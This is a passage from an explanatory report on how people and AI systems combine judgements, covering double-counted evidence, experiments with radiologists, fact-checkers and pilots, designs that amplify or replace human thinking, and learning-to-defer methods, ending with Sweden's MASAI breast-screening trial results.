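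But suppose the AI reads the same test result as the doctor, in the same way. It then flags the same people, and a flagged person's chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's flag for independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%.

#### A model of overlap

Amin and colleagues build a general model of this mistake. A person and an AI each estimate some quantity from a set of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both estimates are but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. The average squared error of the person's final estimate is

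**1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²**, where ***T* = *p* + *h* + *a***

*h* and *a* are the precision of the human's and the AI's estimates, and *p* is the precision of what was known beforehand. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better. The first term, 1/*T*, is what the error would be if the two estimates were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The person's error alone is 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI's alone is 1/(*p* + *a*).

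If the overlap is less than one half, the AI helps the person however weak it is, because most of what it adds is new. Above one half, it helps only if *a* is greater than (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1). A weak AI then does harm, because the person learns little from it and becomes too sure of what they already knew. If *p* and *h* are both 1, so that *a* is the AI's precision relative to the person's, the model gives these results:

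| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | *a* below 1.55 | *a* above 1.55 |
| Two-thirds | *a* below 0.67 | *a* from 0.67 to 1.11 | *a* above 1.11 |
| 85% | *a* below 1 | Never | *a* above 1 |

The harm can be small. With an overlap of 85% and an AI precision of 0.7, the person's error rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always do at least as well with the AI as either of them would alone.

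The model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research. The model includes only one kind of mistake, but people may also misjudge the AI's accuracy or their own.

#### Radiologists and the same X-ray

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI, although there was some room for improvement. They seem to have double-counted the evidence that they and the AI both had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its estimates with the radiologists' scored 0.88. The radiologists could also use the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw and which reduced the average error of their estimates by 4%.

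An uncertain AI can mislead people when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose that a condition is present in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI, going by the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will raise their own, to 72% if they give the AI's estimate full weight. A radiologist who realised that the AI had relied only on the same shadow would have no reason to raise it.

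The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that would be correct if it were independent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in this example would end up with an estimate of about 50%, which is still too high. On average, the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates when the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, and they became less accurate in that range.

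The average also hides differences between radiologists, since 48% of them improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests another remedy, which is to train AI to focus on information that people are not already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist. Amin and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

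### Overconfident fact-checkers

People can also fail to benefit from an AI whose estimates differ a lot from their own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. Participants could search the web, but the AI could not. People's unaided estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), both among true statements and among false ones.

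In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But people and the AI were good at different statements. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. When it gave 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

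In the second stage, the researchers tested five ways of dividing the work on 2,000 other people. The AI's accuracy alone is included for comparison:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see only whether the probability is low, middling or high | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
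| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, who see its probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probability made people more accurate, but not as accurate as the AI alone. The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people did contribute something. Nearly all of that gain came from giving people the statements the AI was unsure about. Showing them its probability for those statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

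Participants' main mistake was overconfidence. Statements they rated definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they rated definitely true were false 16% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

The radiologists, by contrast, gave roughly the right weight to their own judgement and too little to the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two experiments that differed in many other ways. If it is right, radiologists would benefit most from evidence of how good the AI is, and amateurs from evidence of how often they themselves are wrong.

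### Can people learn whom to trust?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, gave people no practice, and didn't tell them the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 gave this outcome feedback.

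| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. In the table, only the negative result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. But there is fairly strong evidence that, among experiments with explanations, those with feedback did better. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

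This pattern makes sense because an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, as the misleading ones did with medical students. But someone who learns the correct answer each time can gradually work out which explanations to believe.

The evidence is still weak, and Berger and colleagues call their findings tentative. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the ten that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern did hold when Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The 24 effect sizes for explanations with feedback also come from ten studies at most. On the other hand, most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case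 data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

The fact-checking experiment is consistent with this. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, but the AI gave them only a probability, with no explanation. They remained overconfident, and with the AI's help they did no better than the AI alone.

Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt to be useful. Such feedback is easy to provide on statements from Wikipedia but much harder on medical diagnoses.

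### As the AI gets better

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how their results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best arrangement would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the benefit of involving them would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people saw the new model's probability and decided every case themselves, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% without AI and 86.4% for the model alone.

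These figures are projections that assume people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024. They may also understate how good the model is. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Amin and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. If people keep double-counting the evidence they share with the AI, a sufficiently precise AI does better alone at any level of overlap. The overlap stays about the same as the AI gets better at using its existing sources, but it can change when the AI gains new ones. For example, an AI that could read the patient's clinical history would have information that only the radiologists had in the chest X-ray experiment.

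## How does AI that amplifies thinking differ from AI that replaces it?

AI amplifies thinking if the person still forms the ideas and weighs the evidence, while the AI helps by, for example, finding evidence or checking their reasoning. It replaces thinking if the person only accepts or rejects a finished answer, as in most of the experiments so far. Experiments with pilots suggest that amplifying designs mislead people less when the AI is wrong, though they can still do some harm. The evidence on whether they improve decisions overall is mixed.

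Augmentation concerns results, so an AI can augment people without amplifying their thinking. Someone who copies every answer from a more accurate AI will do better than they would alone, which counts as augmentation even though the AI has replaced their thinking.

### Where the idea came from

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership of this kind in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had tracked his own working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

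In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, so that changing any part of it changes how the person thinks. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and showed how much it slowed writing. He argued that people who had only such pencils would record and organise their ideas differently.

### Why failed automation makes a poor partner

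Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, sort tools by whether they require the user's expertise. An automatic transmission replaces the skill of changing gear, whereas a stethoscope is little use to someone who can't interpret what they hear. They argue that a tool built to automate a task usually gets in the expert's way when it falls short, rather than working as a collaborator.

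One example is a chest X-ray AI that, on average, did not make radiologists more accurate. Its developers built it to read an image as a radiologist would, but without the patient's history. When two doctors disagree, each can point out what the other has missed, and they may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had considered. This AI gave only a number, so a radiologist who disagreed with it had no explanation to examine.

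Autor and Manyika compare two cockpit aids, the autopilot and the head-up display. On Air France 447, the autopilot flew without help until it disconnected, and the crew then faced a stream of confusing warnings. A head-up display is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol showing where the aircraft is heading. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout, so if the screen fails during a landing, nobody has to take over suddenly. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with a head-up display than when they use automatic landing. They give no figures, and some of the difference may come from pilots using automatic landing in the worst visibility.

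The argument for AI that amplifies thinking holds only while the automation is imperfect. Autor and Manyika agree that people shouldn't have to collaborate with automation that works reliably, such as a gearbox or a lift. In August 2025 they expected AI to be unable to replace experts for most of the next decade. That estimate already looks too long for some tasks. In the fact-checking projections for GPT-5.6 Sol, involving people added almost nothing.

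### Three tests

Three questions help to tell whether a system amplifies or replaces its user's thinking:

1. Who forms the first hypothesis, the person or the system?
2. Does the person see evidence, or only a verdict?
3. Can the person still do the task without the tool?

A head-up display does well on all three. The pilot plans the landing, the display shows what the aircraft is doing without giving instructions, and the pilot gets practice from every landing.

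People's first hypothesis affects what they look for next. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

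An AI that gives a verdict instead of evidence adds a second problem for the person using it. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI has to work out what is wrong with the patient and also whether to trust the AI. Most explanations of AI outputs help only with deciding whether to trust the AI, because they describe how it reached its answer. Miller argues that evidence about the disease would help doctors more.

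Research on skill loss suggests that whether people can still work without the tool depends on how much practice it leaves them. This is the easiest of the three questions to test, because an employer can switch the tool off and measure how people do.

### One skin lesion, three designs

Miller uses the diagnosis of a skin lesion as an example. The lesion could be any of seven conditions, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer. It is on the patient's back, and its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding suggest basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that rarely spreads. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis.

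The table applies three designs to this case. The last row follows Miller's prototype, and the other two are illustrations using the same evidence.

| Design | What the doctor sees | Who forms the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finished recommendation | "Basal cell carcinoma", with the features that support it | The AI |
| Critic | Nothing at first. If the doctor records basal cell carcinoma, a warning that the asymmetry and recent colour change do not fit | The doctor |
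| Evaluative AI | A shortlist of three conditions, with evidence for and against any that the doctor chooses to examine | The doctor, from the AI's shortlist |

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the first approach "recommend and defend". The doctor learns why the AI chose its answer, but not what counts against it.

A critic, or critiquing system, is software that comments on the user's own partial or finished solution. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for open-ended work because a critic can be useful without containing enough knowledge to solve the whole problem. Critics also suit people who are unwilling to give up the decision.

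Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for a system that gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the person. Miller compares it to a friend called Prudence, who asks what you are planning and tells you its strengths and weaknesses. Another friend, Bluster, always announces the right answer and then justifies it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But liking an idea at a talk doesn't reliably predict using it at work. Miller also cites experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but was the design participants liked least.

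Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays "Bluster", because the AI still eventually gives its answer, with reasons only for that answer. With evaluative AI, the doctor can ask about melanoma even if the system rates it less likely. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents working software that does this for images of skin lesions.

### Pilots who saw a bad plan first

An experiment on flight planning from the early 1990s shows how much the timing of a suggestion can matter. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of flights to avoid bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

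- Pilots sketched a route, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes.
- Pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, before the pilot asked for one.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and so automatically suggested a bad route, between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. The researchers had chosen this case to see whether pilots would notice the problem.

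One of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Each design had ten pilots, so the smaller number was at most two, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997), a later account that covers 27 flight dispatchers as well as the pilots, concludes that a suggestion that comes early in people's own thinking affects how they assess the situation and compare alternatives, and can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

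The pilots' comments as they worked suggest how this happens. In an earlier case with a different storm, pilots who sketched their own route had to choose where to turn back towards their destination. While choosing, they saw that one option passed close to the forecast storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten took a wider route. All but two of the pilots who could get a route from the computer looked at it on a national map and decided it was fine. The shorter route was reasonable in that case, but the pilots who accepted it had skipped the step that revealed the risk.

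Smith and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for why people accept a computer's bad plan. On the San Antonio flight, pilots who got the automatic suggestion explored different directions more often than those who only sketched. One of them drew a western route, rejected it because of turbulence, and accepted the computer's eastern one. Afterwards he said he would prefer to go west. Another pilot, who got no suggestion, chose the same eastern route after concentrating on a few storm cells near the start, and he also changed his mind afterwards. People can fixate on their own bad plans as well as on a computer's.

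Sketching had drawbacks too. In another case, four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south around a storm, although the northern route had better winds. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots had not looked at the wind map. The computer's search was better at finding an efficient route, but pilots were more likely to notice what could go wrong with a route when they drew it themselves.

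### Critics in the blood bank

A critiquing program comments only after a person has started work, so it cannot suggest the first idea. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested one in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). It was built for hospital technologists who check a patient's blood for antibodies that would attack donated red cells. The technologists marked up test results on a screen, ruling out antibodies one by one, and the program commented when it detected a mistake. Technologists who received critiques made fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same screen without them.

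*The transfusion medicine tutor* (1996) used an expert system to teach the same task to students. None of the 15 students in the main group solved the case they attempted before the lessons, but 13 or 14 of them (87% to 93%) solved the cases they attempted afterwards. A control group improved by only 20%. An instructor taught the lessons with the software, so the software may not account for the whole gain. The result still suggests that a computer can build people's skill by responding to their own work. Nobody has shown whether technologists who work with a critic for years keep that skill.

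A critiquing system can flag only the mistakes it detects, and a technologist who sees no warning may assume the work is correct. People could then check their work less carefully because they expect the system to catch their errors. The blood-bank experiment does not rule out this problem.

### Support while the person is still deciding

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, studied pilots who have to divert to another airport, for example because of a medical emergency on board. Pilots prepare for this throughout a flight by following the weather and keeping a backup plan. An AI recommendation helps only at the moment of choice, and then gives them something extra to check. The pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to have to question it every time.

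Zhang and colleagues therefore built a tool that gave continuous hints about each nearby airport, such as a storm on the way there or a slippery runway. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots each used one of four versions:

- data about the airports, with no AI;
- recommendations in an emergency;
- continuous hints;
- continuous hints in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

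In one scenario, the AI's evaluation made Hanover look like the best airport but did not account for heavy traffic there. Pilots who got only recommendations were significantly more likely to choose Hanover than pilots who had no AI. Pilots who got hints, with or without recommendations, chose Hanover less often than the recommendation-only group but still more often than pilots with no AI. Each version had only about eight pilots, so the study is better evidence for how the designs rank than for the size of the differences.

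Recommendations did not save time compared with hints, because pilots had to work backwards from the suggested airport to check whether it made sense. In another scenario, recommendations did speed up decisions for pilots who had already received hints in normal flight. Those pilots had a plan in mind, and the recommendation confirmed it. Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful if they come towards the end of the decision.

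Adding explanations to an early recommendation may not help people with the hardest decisions. In an online experiment that Zhang also describes, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. The benefit shrank as decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the highlighting tended to increase overreliance. People who have no idea what the answer is cannot easily judge whether the highlighted words support the AI's answer.

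### Does evaluative AI work?

Nobody had tested evaluative AI when Miller proposed it, and the results since then conflict. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they saw recommendations, or explanations with no recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants saw evidence only if they asked for it, and made little use of it. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

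Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied both how many mistakes people make and what kinds. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a false theme. Participants worked either without AI or with one of four AI designs, and the AI was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. People who explored evidence with no recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, and those who got a plain recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds. But recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence.

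#### Measuring how much evidence people need

Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes that someone accepts and *F* the share of false themes that they accept. The function *Z* converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Then

**sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)**

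**threshold = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]**

A lower threshold means that the person accepts a theme on weaker evidence. These are the estimated changes compared with people who had no AI:

| Design | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

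Suppose someone has a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. They accept 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones. If their threshold falls by 0.34, they accept 63% of real themes and 25% of false ones. When half of the themes are real, their accuracy only rises from 67% to 69%, but in a police investigation, the additional false themes could mean more accusations against innocent people.

Whether the change is harmful depends on how bad it is to accept a false theme compared with missing a real one. Participants without AI were cautious about accepting themes, so a lower threshold also meant that people missed fewer real ones. A doctor screening for cancer might want a lower threshold for the same reason.

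The study is also weak evidence that evaluative AI avoids the problem. Evaluative AI's estimated effect on the threshold was about half that of a plain recommendation, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the two designs may not differ in effect. Benk and Miller say that experts were as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of such puzzles. The clearest finding is that tools for exploring alternatives did not cancel the effect of a recommendation shown alongside them.

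### Where the distinction breaks down

A system that gives people evidence instead of an answer can still do harm. In the nurse study, the highlighted data misled participants even without a prediction, and Zhang's hints drew some pilots towards Hanover. Evaluative AI has a similar weakness, because a model selects both the evidence and the shortlist. If the model wrongly leaves melanoma off the list of three, a doctor may never ask about it.

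The same product can also amplify one person's thinking and replace another's. Autor and Manyika observe that experts often use chatbots to test and develop ideas, while novices treat them as oracles. The three tests therefore apply to how a particular person uses a tool. A lawyer who drafts an argument and asks a chatbot to attack it is using the chatbot as a critic. A student who asks the same chatbot to write the argument is letting it form the first hypothesis, and may not know enough to find its mistakes.

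Full automation is sometimes safer than a weak partnership, and in the fact-checking experiment it was slightly more accurate than letting people decide every case with the AI's help. If an AI is reliably better alone than with a person, and the system can fall back to a safe state after a failure without a person's skill, keeping a person in the decision may only add mistakes. Autor and Manyika warn against automating a whole job when the machine can do only part of it. General Motors tried this at a factory it opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

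The slowest design in Benk and Miller's experiment also took 19.6 seconds longer per decision than the fastest, which would add more than five hours over 1,000 decisions. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. For decisions made in large numbers, Miller accepts that recommendations may work better.

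### Can automation and human control both be high?

Shneiderman illustrates his two axes, automation and human control, with a hospital pump for pain relief. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. Sensors that adjust the dose would add automation, and a button the patient presses for more would add control. A pump with both lets the patient ask for relief while software prevents an overdose and staff monitor the pump's use.

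Shneiderman's two-axis framework is useful because it encourages designers to look for such combinations. But the patient decides when to request more, while the software controls the maximum dose, and giving the patient more control over that maximum would mean giving the software less. Autor and Manyika make a related point when they argue that an AI can automate some tasks and collaborate on others, but cannot do both at once in the same task. The two axes describe the pump as a whole well, but a designer still has to decide whether the patient or the software controls each part.

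People can also have formal authority over a system without being able to control it well in practice. The crew of Air France 447 had a highly automated aircraft and full authority to fly it by hand, so a designer could have rated it high on both automation and human control. But the crew did not understand the situation and lacked practice at flying in those conditions. Shneiderman's framework has no agreed scale for either axis, so it does not specify how much such gaps should lower the control score.

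A digital camera sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and a photographer who dislikes the result can change the settings and try again. Pilots and surgeons may get only one attempt, so they need to understand the automated part well enough to correct it while it is running.

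## Which cases should the system pass to a person?

In the fact-checking experiment, the most accurate arrangement used deferral, where the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. A system should defer when the person is less likely than the AI to get the case wrong, by enough to justify the reviewer's time. That depends on how unsure the AI is, how good the person is at that kind of case, and how busy they are.

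### The basic rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. The expected loss from answering is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss an error causes, while the loss from declining is fixed. The machine should decline whenever the expected loss from answering is greater.

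When a person decides the declined cases, the cost of declining includes that person's mistakes as well as their time. The system should therefore defer when

**cost of an error × AI's chance of error > cost of an error × person's chance of error + cost of review**

Dividing by the cost of an error gives a threshold for the AI's chance of error:

**AI's chance of error > person's chance of error + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)**

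Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $2 and people get 10% of cases wrong. The system should then pass a case to a person when the AI's chance of error is above 12%, which is the 10% human error rate plus 2% for the review. If people err on 20% of the hard cases they are sent, the threshold rises to 22%. When the AI has a 15% chance of error, letting it decide has an expected cost of $15. Passing the case to a person has an expected cost of $12 if that person errs 10% of the time, but $22 if they err 20% of the time. A designer who assumes a 10% human error rate when the true rate is 20% will therefore send people some cases that the AI would have decided at a lower expected cost.

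Often one kind of error does more harm than another, and the system then needs two thresholds. Suppose that missing a disease counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 20 and passing a case to a doctor as 5 overall, including the doctor's own mistakes. The system should clear a patient only if the chance of disease is below 5%, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 5, the same as passing the case on. It should declare a patient ill only if the chance is above 75%, because a 25% chance of a false alarm is also an expected loss of 5. Everyone in between should see the doctor, so a patient with a 10% chance of disease gets a review even though the AI is 90% sure that they are healthy.

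### Learning to defer

Chow's fixed cost treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the system learns which cases the person handles well or badly and takes that into account when deciding what to pass on. In their example, an AI that screens for melanoma is bad at recognising a type with no pigment. Under a fixed cost, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases.

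Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss function, a measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible. For a case *x*, let *y* be the correct answer, *h*(*x*) the AI's answer and *m* the person's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The loss is

***L* = average of { [1 − *r*(*x*)] × 1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × 1[*m* ≠ *y*] }**

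where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the loss is the share of cases in which whoever made the decision got it wrong. A designer can add the cost of review to the second term. Without that cost, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about this particular case as the AI's best answer is.

Training a model directly on this loss is impractical, because each case counts as either 0 or 1 and a small change to the model usually changes nothing. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total weight of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", then picks the option with the most weight. For each training case, the penalty is

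**−log(weight on the correct answer) − 1[*m* = *y*] × log(weight on "defer")**

If the person got the training case wrong, the second term disappears and the model learns only the correct answer. If the person got it right, the model also learns to put weight on "defer". Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing the penalty gives the best deferral rule. For example, if the AI's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 90% chance, the ideal weights are 0.37 on that answer and 0.47 on "defer", so the system defers.

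A simpler method is to train the AI alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare it with the AI's. That works if the model is flexible enough to learn the whole task. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where it is not. The data contain two groups, the person is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only separate the possible answers with a straight line. A model trained alone fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. A model trained to defer leaves the larger group to the person and fits its line to the smaller one. However, this specialised model does poorly when nobody is available to take the other cases.

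Learning to defer also requires records of people's decisions on cases with known answers. The records need not come from the person who will review cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

### When reviewers are busy or tired

The early methods assume that a reviewer is always available. Suppose a hospital's radiologists have time to review only 10% of scans. Sending them the scans the AI is least sure about could waste their time. If the AI has a 40% chance of error on one scan and the radiologist has a 38% chance, a review reduces the chance of error by only two percentage points. On another scan, where the chances are 15% and 3%, a review reduces it by 12 points.

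*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy gives the person the cases on which their advantage over the AI is largest, until they have their full share. With several reviewers, each has a "shadow price", a penalty that is higher for those in greater demand. Each case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty. The paper's algorithm estimates the penalties as it runs by tracking how far each reviewer is above their target share of the work.

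A target share does not reflect the current length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) count the delay each deferred case causes for later ones as part of the cost of review. In the earlier example, if passing on one more case caused delays worth 5, the threshold would rise from 12% to 17%, then fall as the queue cleared. The researchers tested their method on mathematical and medical questions answered by a language model. Taking the queue into account helped only when experts could not keep up with the cases they were sent. With a moving threshold, a person may check a case on a quiet morning but not an identical one on a busy afternoon, which a hospital might find hard to justify to a patient.

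Reviewers also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Two recent methods try to allow for such changes:

- Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that reviewers improve as they warm up and then get worse with each case they receive. Their system weighs the benefit of deferring a case now against the effect on the reviewer's later accuracy, and keeps the reviewer's workload between a minimum and a maximum.
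- Mou and colleagues' system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session. It then adjusts its deferrals according to whether that reviewer's recent answers were correct.

Mou and colleagues tested their system on pictures of everyday objects, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real people. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. In a test with chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologists' fatigue to tell the methods apart. These results therefore show that a system can adapt to fatigue, but not how much patients would benefit.

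In the picture test, withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. If the same is true of real radiologists, a hospital might get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends them fewer cases when they are usually tired.

Other researchers have extended learning-to-defer methods so that they choose among several experts, as in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability.

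### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from a much simpler system. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to reading by two radiologists without AI.

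Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. A commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10:

| Score | Who read the mammogram |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist, with AI marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with AI marks |
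| 9.8 or above (part of the group scored 10) | Two radiologists, with AI marks and an instruction to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |
| No score, usually because the software failed | Two radiologists, as in standard screening |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading.

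The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published that result in January 2026. The table combines it with the earlier findings:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
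|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

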